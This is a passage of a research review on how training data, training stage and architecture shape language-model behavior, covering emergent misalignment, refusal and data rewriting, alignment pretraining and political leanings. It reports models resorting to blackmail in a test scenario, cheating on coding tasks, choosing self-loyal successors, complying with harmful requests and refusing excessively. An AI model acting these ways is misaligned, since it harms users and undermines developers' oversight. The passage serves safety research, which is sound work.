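The team also used OpenAssistant, a natural dataset of conversations written by people, in which about 2 to 3% of the entries are toxic. Fine-tuning on its English portion raised a Qwen model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that a simple activation score ranked as safest gave the same 67 on the benchmark and an evil score of 0.8. Training on less data may explain some of the difference in the evil score, because that score generally rose with the amount of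 data.

### Replacing a response instead of deleting it

Deleting a training example removes one lesson but doesn't teach the model what to do instead. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, then compared deleting those examples, counting them twice, and keeping the prompts but rewriting the responses. They retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the data in the same order each time.

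The main test was whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. Deleting the suspected examples or counting them twice had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples so that they declined to answer made the models decline more often, and rewriting them so that they gave an answer had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples.

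The team repeated the experiment for safety refusals on OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on two tests of resistance to harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. The "influential" examples are the ones EK-FAC predicted would strengthen refusal.

| Change | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
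| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Removing the influential examples weakened refusal less than removing random ones, so the influence scores did not predict the effect of deletion. Rewriting the responses in the influential examples to comply cut the HarmBench score in half. On WildJailbreak, though, rewriting random examples this way weakened refusal almost as much, so the choice of examples mattered less there than the new responses.

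Rewriting the influential examples also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. When the rewritten examples taught refusal, the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. But the score also fell to 0.252 when the rewritten examples taught compliance, and excessive refusal can't explain that drop.

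Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) found a sharper contrast between deleting and replacing data. The team fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts. When a larger Gemini model wrote the responses, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When the responses came from Olmo's own dataset, both behaviors largely disappeared.

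The researchers then changed only the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about the year, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's removed the confusion. The same happened for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

According to the team, when no example covers a situation, the model generalizes from the remaining Gemini responses. A replacement response supplies the missing example. This makes deletion a poor test of where a behavior came from, because the deleted examples may have caused it and the remaining ones may be enough to produce it without them.

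These results also cast some doubt on the idea that a model's habits all come from one character. When the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong, its displays of negative emotion depended on the prompts used in fine-tuning and hardly at all on which model had written the responses. If all three traits came from a single "Gemini character", they should have changed together.

Searching for text that resembles a behavior can also fail because the form of an example matters as well as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that cause emergent misalignment when amplified. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment,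 but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Removing the villain stories from a fine-tuning set might therefore have changed the model's behavior very little, even though the stories resemble that behavior.

### What a failed removal leaves open

You can't tell whether a filter will remove a behavior from how broad the behavior is or whether it is new to the model. Emergent misalignment is broad, and fine-tuning probably elicits it rather than teaching it, but filtering prevents it. Validating feelings is a narrow habit that Rosser and Lee think fine-tuning taught, but their filters mostly failed to remove it. In the successful cases, the examples that caused the behavior were a recognizable group, and the remaining data couldn't produce the behavior without them. That was true of the risky financial advice and probably of the preference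 pairs that rewarded harmful compliance.

General assistant habits are harder to remove because so many examples can produce them. Suppose 20,000 of 25,000 fine-tuning examples are orderly, helpful answers, and any 1,000 of them are enough to make the model present both sides of an issue. If a developer uses a perfect ranking to remove a quarter of the dataset, 13,750 of these examples remain and the behavior doesn't change. Removing all 20,000 would end the behavior, so the developer would be wrong to conclude that the data were unimportant.

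Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than merging the effects of single-subject training into one model could explain. The data that causes a behavior may therefore have a stronger effect, as well as being harder to find, when it is spread across subjects.

Filtering can also appear to remove a behavior while leaving part of its cause in place. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures with only 5% bad examples, the models showed no misalignment on the tests, but an internal feature linked to toxic characters was already more active. A developer who filters until the measured rate reaches zero could end up with a model like this, and some further bad data in a later training stage might then bring the behavior back.

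If removing the suspected examples doesn't remove the behavior, a developer can add them to a dataset that doesn't produce it, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal. If the behavior then appears, those examples are enough to cause it in that setting, even if other examples could too. The developer can also keep the prompts and replace the responses, first for the suspected group and then for the whole dataset. If the behavior persists with every response replaced, it probably comes from the prompts, the earlier stages of training, or something other than the data.

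## How much is settled in pretraining and how much afterwards?

Pretraining seems to determine which tendencies a model has available, and often which of them it favors. Post-training can greatly change how often and how strongly those tendencies appear. The evidence is patchy because few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most compare existing models or change only the later stages of training.

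### Two base models and two instruction datasets

One design that avoids the expense of pretraining new models is to fine-tune two existing pretrained models, known as base models, on each of two datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design to find the source of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people. In its test for anchoring, the model plays a manager deciding what share of some testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. One version of the question first asks whether the manager intends to assign more than 74%. If this irrelevant number raises the model's answer, the model gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no consistent effect.

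The base models were OLMo-7B, a forerunner of Olmo 3, and T5-11B, an older model from Google. The datasets were Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan, a set of single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. The team trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, making 12 models, and scored them on 32 biases. The table shows the average scores for two of the biases.

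| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (on valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

In this study, the sign of belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) depends on the base model, while the score for loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) depends on the dataset. With 32 biases, a few patterns this clear could appear by chance, so the team also analyzed all the scores together.

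They treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distance between every two models. From these distances they calculated a *silhouette score*. Suppose a model's average distance is 0.9 to the other models with the same base and 1.0 to the models with the other base. Its silhouette is the difference divided by the larger distance, (1.0 − 0.9)/1.0 = 0.1. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and one near 0 means the groups overlap.

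Grouping the models by base gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base was statistically significant, so the base mattered more than the dataset, but both groupings are weak. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Based on the published scores for each seed, models with the same base and the same dataset were still about 1.1 apart, so much of the distance between any two models comes from the seed.

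The team also used separate scores for each test scenario, about 6,000 per model. An algorithm with no information about how the models were trained used these scores to sort them by base model, with two exceptions. Both groupings were weak but statistically significant on these finer scores, at 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for dataset, and the gap between them was smaller than on the coarser scores.

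### What differs between two base models

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, but "pretraining" here means everything that happened before fine-tuning, not only the text the models learned from. The experiment can't show which part of it shaped the biases, because OLMo and T5 differ in text, architecture, objective, size and starting weights. T5 reads its input with one part of the network and writes its answer with another, and it learned by filling in gaps in text. OLMo has no such division and learned to predict the next token.

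The result also depends on which models and datasets the team chose, just as variance shares depend on the population. It could have been reversed if the two base models had been similar or the two datasets had taught opposite habits. The fine-tuning may also have been too light. The team used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. After averaging over seeds, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original, fully fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

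A smaller comparison avoids some of these problems. Itzhak and colleagues took six models that other researchers had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Both base models are transformers of about the same size trained on next-token prediction, so they don't differ greatly in architecture or objective. The silhouette scores were similar to before, at 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by fine-tuning dataset.

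This makes it less likely that the first result was due only to T5's unusual design. But neither Meta nor Mistral published its pretraining data, and the two models still differ in details of their architecture and training. There were also too few models for a significance test. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in ten.

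Grouping models by dataset also misses any change that all post-training makes, since a shared change creates no differences between the models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) provides some evidence of such changes. It compares models with people across a large collection of psychology experiments. Base models matched human behavior better than post-trained ones, and the gap was wider in newer generations of models. The gap was among the largest for reasoning, possibly because base models pick up human heuristics and biases that training for correct answers then overwrites. So even when a bias comes from pretraining, post-training can determine whether users see it.

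### Changing only the documents about AI

Researchers have to pretrain again to isolate the effect of pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. It compared four models with the same architecture and objective, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and the content about AI differed between models.

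For one model, the team removed most text about AI, along with stories about evil machines, and repeated some of the remaining text to replace it. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These included news stories, research papers and film plots. The AI makes the choice its developers would want in one model's documents but not in the other's.

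The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions. The other questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

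| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is closer to no preference than to a bad one. The rise to 51% is small, but the drop to 9% and the similar drop on the textbook questions are clear.

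Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, modeled on Olmo 3's. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned examples 9% of the time. Post-training reduced the gap from 36 points to 25. The differences persisted through further fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

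The misaligned examples had a less predictable effect. They made the base model slightly more misaligned, but after post-training that model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behavior if it has learned what that behavior looks like. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of base training, the increase in misalignment persisted after post-training. They had the resources for only one run of each version, so chance may explain some of these smaller differences, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points.

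The experiment is more doubtful as evidence about behavior. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. The textbook questions were new, but they had the same two-option format and covered similar dangers. Midtraining and fine-tuning also included multiple-choice questions, so the models had practiced the format. Early readers suspected that much of the effect came from this similarity between the documents and the test. One guessed that the same documents would work about as well later in training.

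A later comparison partly supports that guess. When the team added aligned documents only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as many tokens, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The documents' content seems to have mattered more than whether they came early.

Other readers objected to the idea behind the experiment, arguing that a capable agent could seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, whether or not it has read stories about AIs that do so. Two-option questions put to a small model can't test this. Some also worried that a model that has read nothing about AI would lack the background to judge its own actions. That concern applies more to removing the text than to adding good examples, which worked better.

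### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, with more realistic evaluations. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

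On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. In ordinary chat, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents behaved about equally well on most tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, but worse on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

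These results limit what we can conclude from the 9% figure. The effect survived post-training in both studies, but mainly on questions that resembled the documents. OpenAI also found that, on nearly all the chat tests, reinforcement learning improved the models' behavior and had a larger effect than the documents. With either set of documents, the model behaved at least as well in chat as it did with none, so reading about the subject may have helped regardless of how the stories ended.

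We still can't conclude that post-training erased what the documents taught, because the documents may never have affected chat or agent behavior. OpenAI also used far fewer tokens of these documents than Tice and colleagues used in their main experiment, and added them only after pretraining. Using more tokens or adding them earlier might have had a broader effect.

### Where harmful characters come from

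Emergent misalignment gives another way to look for traces of pretraining. If narrow fine-tuning mostly elicits a harmful character that the model could already play, the model must have learned that character earlier in training. Vetter and colleagues looked for it in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some with a recognizable meaning. They then selected features that were more active after fine-tuning on bad advice than after fine-tuning on good advice.

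One feature in Gemma 3, a Google model, activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Amplifying it in a copy of the model fine-tuned only on good advice made up to 62% of the answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice had made at most 35% misaligned.

The web documents that activated such features most strongly included stories about villains, accounts of abuse and coercion, and political opinion blogs. Some features had no typical subject. Those linked to sarcasm responded to mockery and cynicism on many topics, so the relevant text may be spread thinly across the web.

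Fine-tuning on such documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after the team cleaned them up and paired each with a prompt it could plausibly answer. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that was incoherent in 32% of its answers. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with only 5% of answers incoherent.

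The subject matter still made a difference. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on questions and answers written from random documents, compared with 10.4% for those written from the villain-related documents with the same training settings. Human web text did not cause the effect in these tests, but that may be because web pages make poor chat responses. To test whether human authorship matters, researchers would need harmful answers that people wrote to real questions.

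The experiment also can't show that villain stories created the features. The documents came from Olmo 3's training corpus, a stand-in for the four models' own data, which are secret. All four models had already been instruction-tuned, so finding a feature in them before the harmful fine-tuning doesn't prove that it came from pretraining.

Checkpoints from a single training run are better evidence on timing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions in the activations of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 12 billion tokens. Adding one of these early directions to the finished assistant's activations made the assistant show more of the corresponding trait. Results were similar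 for Apertus, a multilingual model trained on different data.

The directions kept changing after that. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining (1 would mean identical directions). Humor had barely emerged even by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the characters and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. In their tests, fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite direction, while preference tuning weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic directions.

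This is good evidence that the capacity for flattery exists early, but it doesn't measure how much the model flatters when nobody changes its activations. If preference tuning controls that amount, it could still account for nearly all of the flattery that users notice.

More bad examples in pretraining don't always make emergent misalignment worse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments on small models pretrained on artificial tasks, where some examples followed a "misaligned" version of the rules. The share of these examples had little effect on how far misalignment spread after fine-tuning on an easy task. For a hard task, the ratio of that spread to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. In the one test on ordinary text, Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents did not protect models against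 emergent misalignment.

### Opinions at successive stages

Political opinions are easier to follow through training because researchers can measure them in both the data and the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify documents from each stage of Olmo 3's training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in pretraining, 6.3 to 1 in supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 to 1 in preference tuning. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the text in the later stages, compared with 5.4% on average in pretraining corpora.

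The team also asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one supporting free childcare. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, though its answers were less consistent. Post-training mostly strengthened these leanings. This fits Rosser and Lee's finding that a liberal slant appeared even after fine-tuning only on code.

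Across the eight issues, the stances in the data correlated with those of the model at 0.91 or more at every stage. We can't infer from these correlations which dataset was responsible, because the pretraining corpora of three different model families correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. Olmo's opinions would probably also match a corpus it never saw. To show that the data cause the slant, someone would have to change the political content and train again.

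In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. A language model then judged whether the models' answers to 550 questions supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Since both versions started from the same weights, the difference between them must come from fine-tuning, even though neither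 dataset was meant to teach political views.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on standard datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses usually express similar values. But some of the changes they measured were not small. One method raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. When the team built pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, preference tuning could shift opinions much further, though how far depended on the algorithm.

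Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in Gemini, where most safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and few from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind doesn't claim this holds for other models, and the finding doesn't show how much comes from pretraining and how much from supervised fine-tuning.

All these opinion studies measure a model's answers when someone asks for its views, and those answers may not match its behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) examines personality traits at different training stages and reports a gap between models' descriptions of themselves and their behavior. A model that describes itself as neutral on immigration could still write a slanted summary of a news story on the subject.

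The stages can also interact in ways that testing the model after each one would not reveal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares copies of a model that differ only in the last stretch of continued pretraining. All of them learned to refuse harmful requests through the same fine-tuning, but later preference tuning or reinforcement learning could weaken that refusal by different amounts. The same post-training might therefore preserve refusal in one model and weaken it in another because of differences in the text they were trained on before they learned to refuse.

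## How much does the architecture change when the data stay the same?

Models with different architectures that train on the same text reach similar benchmark losses and give similar probabilities to ordinary words. They can still differ a lot in how well they retrieve information from a prompt, how they handle long inputs, and which method they use to solve a problem. We mostly don't know whether they also differ in flattery or honesty, because experiments with matched data have mostly measured other things.

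*The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a post by James Betker of OpenAI (jbetker, 2023), makes the boldest claim that only the data matter. The post argues that nearly all models with enough weights and training time end up at the same point if they train on the same dataset, so architecture and optimizer settings only affect how efficiently they get there. Betker bases this on experience training many models, and reports, for example, that large image generators produced the same images whether they were built from convolutions or from a transformer. The post gives no measurements, and the condition of "enough" weights and training time makes the claim hard to refute, since any remaining difference between two models could mean that they needed more of either.

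### Two ways to remember a prompt

The main alternatives to the transformer differ from it in how they store the text they have already processed. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, and attention searches this record at each step. A *state-space model*, such as Mamba, updates a fixed-size memory with each new token. Researchers often call such designs recurrent or linear models. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a standard attention layer needs 512 megabytes to store a text of about 32,000 tokens, while one of their recurrent layers needs about 1 megabyte for a text of any length.

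Attention and recurrent layers also favor different solutions. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) studied a task in which a model has to estimate an unknown quantity from a series of noisy observations. They worked out the best solution available to the simplest one-layer version of each design. Attention does best by weighting all the observations within its reach about equally. The recurrent layer does best with weights that shrink by a constant factor with each older observation.

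Suppose the observations are 0, 0, 0 and 8, in that order. Averaging them with equal weights gives an estimate of 2. A recurrent layer that halves its memory at each step and adds half of the new observation gives 4. The data don't favor either answer, so the difference comes from an inductive bias in the architecture. Arda and colleagues found that full-sized designs of each type show the same biases as these simple versions.

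### Losses that follow the data

The best evidence for Betker's view comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who asked what determines the relation between a model's loss on one text collection and its loss on another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints from models that differed in data, architecture, size and other settings. For each kind of model, they plotted the loss on web text against the loss on benchmark questions and fitted a curve called a shifted power law:

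benchmark loss ≈ K × (web loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that dataset could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. If K and κ are both 1, E₁ is 2, and E₂ is 3, then a model with a web loss of 3 has a benchmark loss of 4. With more training, its web loss might fall to 2.5, which would lower its benchmark loss to 3.5.

Changing the pretraining data moved the models onto a clearly different curve. Changing the model's size or switching between Mamba and the transformer Llama hardly moved them. The table compares models with about 420 million weights after training on 8 billion tokens. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the average covers five benchmarks, including MMLU.

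| Training data | MMLU loss, Mamba | MMLU loss, Llama | Average benchmark loss, Mamba | Average benchmark loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.14 | 2.24 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.51 | 4.46 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 5.04 | 5.33 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu cut the MMLU loss by more than half, while changing the architecture shifted it by at most 0.29. The architecture may still have a small effect. With FineWeb-Edu, Mamba had a lower average benchmark loss than Llama despite a slightly higher loss on general text, and the same was true of a pair of smaller models.

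The curves compare models at equal loss, so they don't show how much training each architecture needs to reach that loss. They also cover only designs in common use. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite one counterexample, in which gradually adding layers during training changed the benchmark accuracy that models reached at a given loss.

Two models with the same benchmark loss can also behave differently, because the loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose two models both give the correct answer a probability of 60%, for a loss of 0.51. One gives the other 40% to "I don't know" and the second gives it to a confident falsehood. The second model misleads its users far more often. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike.

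### Agreement about ordinary words

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the probabilities that different architectures gave to individual words. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, with six seeds each. Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onward, the models' log-probabilities for the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures.

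Three simple statistics explained up to 98% of the variance in these log-probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding text. The models' predictions also went through the same phases, resembling first overall word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, and then those of longer sequences. Transformers with up to 12 billion weights, trained by other groups, followed the same pattern.

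In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast and found that networks with different architectures and training data learned them in a similar order. A small transformer's pattern of successes was closer to an older recurrent network's than to a much larger transformer's. Models that only count sequences of five words had a different pattern, so the shared order seems to reflect an inductive bias common to neural networks.

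These high correlations are less informative about dispositions. Any competent model gives "the" a high probability in many places and a rare noun a low one, and such easy cases produce much of the correlation. Two models could give similar probabilities to nearly every word of a conversation but differ on whether to begin a reply with "Yes" or "No". The team also excluded sentences that a classifier flagged as likely to be toxic, which might have revealed differences in harmful behavior. The three matched architectures had only 130 to 169 million weights and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so they may not have had time to diverge.

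### Differences that appear with more training

Longer training can reveal differences between architectures that small experiments miss. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The study used the same data for all models of the same size and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

One comparison tested *Canon layers*, which mix information between neighboring tokens. For each number in a token's internal representation, the layer adds a weighted sum of that number's values at the token and the three tokens before it. These layers increase the number of weights in a transformer by less than 0.2%. They raised the average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and the 8-billion-weight transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score after training on about 30%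 fewer tokens. In an earlier comparison of models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. The improved transformer also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gain may not come from the Canon layers alone.

So far this fits Betker's claim, because a model that learns faster could still reach the same final behavior. Allen-Zhu's retrieval test is harder to reconcile with it. The prompt lists five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and ends with a question about one of those years. Guessing among the five would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the results for models with 8 billion weights.

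| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | 50.2% |

The benchmark average did not show that GDN2, a linear model, retains less of its prompt than an ordinary transformer. GDN2 scored 68.0 and the transformer scored 66.9, so a developer who chose between them on that average would have picked GDN2.

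If a model has a fixed-size memory and there are more possible prompts than memory states, two different prompts will leave the memory in the same state, and the model will have to respond to both in the same way. This test was far below that limit. Each layer's memory in the largest linear models holds about a million numbers, and the answer required only five names and five years. Allen-Zhu therefore concludes that the linear models could have stored the information but were slow to learn how, and doesn't rule out that much longer training or better data would fix this.

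The position of a token matters too. Given 4,000 unrelated tokens, the ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion weights answered 39.8% of the questions correctly, and the version with Canon layers answered 93.1%. At 5,000 tokens, longer than any text in their training, ordinary transformers of all sizes scored at most 2.6%, and the Canon versions scored between 26.7% and 70.2%.

### Replacing most of the attention in Olmo 3

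Developers can combine both kinds of memory. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid, which closely follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 but uses recurrent layers in place of the three quarters of its layers that attend only to recent tokens. During pretraining, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer.

The two savings differ because the hybrid reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy while its loss on web text was still higher than Olmo 3's. They would be equal if benchmark results depended only on that loss, so the architecture may have changed what the model learned as well as how fast it learned. This evidence is weak because MMLU accuracy can jump by 2 or 3 points from one checkpoint to the next.

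Architecture can change which model is better at a given prompt length. After training on long documents, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a retrieval test with prompts of about 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 when the team used the same method to extend both models to longer prompts. Removing the explicit position encoding from the hybrid raised its score to 85.0. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8.

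After pretraining, the models differ in more than architecture. The hybrid is the average of two midtraining runs, as is the larger Olmo 3, but the smaller Olmo 3 is not. Averaging alone could account for the hybrid's 1.4-point gain in math after midtraining.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

*In-context learning* means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that their models needed both the right kind of data and the right kind of architecture to learn this way.

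Each training sequence showed eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. The characters came from many alphabets. A character's label never changed during training, so a model could memorize it. In *bursty* sequences, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so copying its label from there worked as well as memorizing it.

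The test of whether a model had memorized labels or learned to use the prompt involved characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right 50% of the time. Transformers learned to use the prompt only if the same characters recurred within many of the training sequences and the training data contained many different characters, each of them rare. Two kinds of recurrent network with the same number of weights, trained on the same data, never did better than guessing.

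There was usually a tradeoff between using the prompt and recalling labels from training, so a transformer that relied on the prompt was bad at recall. Transformers did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies roughly like those of words in natural language. They could memorize the labels of the common characters and still benefit from using the prompt for the rare ones.

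Later work showed that the conclusion about recurrent networks was too strong. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the task with 13 architectures and more than 1,500 training runs. In their best runs, all the architectures except one simple convolutional network learned from the prompt, including three kinds of recurrent network. But RetNet, a design similar to a state-space model, learned to do this in only 2 of 108 runs. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks with neither attention nor recurrence, can also learn some artificial tasks in context without much more computation than transformers.

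Architecture therefore seems to affect how readily a model learns to use its prompt more than whether it can. The difference can be large even between two transformers. When half the training sequences were bursty, models with Llama 2's design relied strongly on the prompt, while models with GPT-2's design did so consistently only when the share rose to 90%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the way Llama 2 represents position explains the difference. No architecture learned from the prompt when none of the sequences were bursty, so bursty data were still necessary.

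### Different methods for the same task

Models can also get the same answers by different methods. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to report the order of three or five objects after each in a series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods.

The first method combines neighboring rearrangements. Given four of them, the model combines the first two and the last two, then combines the results. Each layer can double the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. The second method first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which for three objects narrows the six possible orders to three. It then finds the right one by a process similar to the first method.

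Both methods worked on sequences about as long as those in training. Models using the first method generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models using the second. When models using the second began to give the wrong order, they often still got the even-or-odd part right. Like the line and the curve through the same three points, the two methods fit the training data equally well and give different results only outside its range.

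Li and colleagues conclude that architecture and initialization had the most influence on which method a model learned, and that size had little. Models with GPT-2's architecture split about evenly between the methods, whether or not they had been pretrained. Models with the architecture of Pythia, another transformer, tended to learn the first method if they started from pretrained weights and the second if they started from random ones.

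But "initialization" here includes pretraining, so it also reflects the pretraining data. The order of the training examples alone could also change the method. When the team first fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models to predict only whether the number of swaps was even or odd, the models consistently switched to the second method. So the experiment is good evidence that architecture affects the choice of method, but not that this effect is independent of the data.

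### Values and honesty

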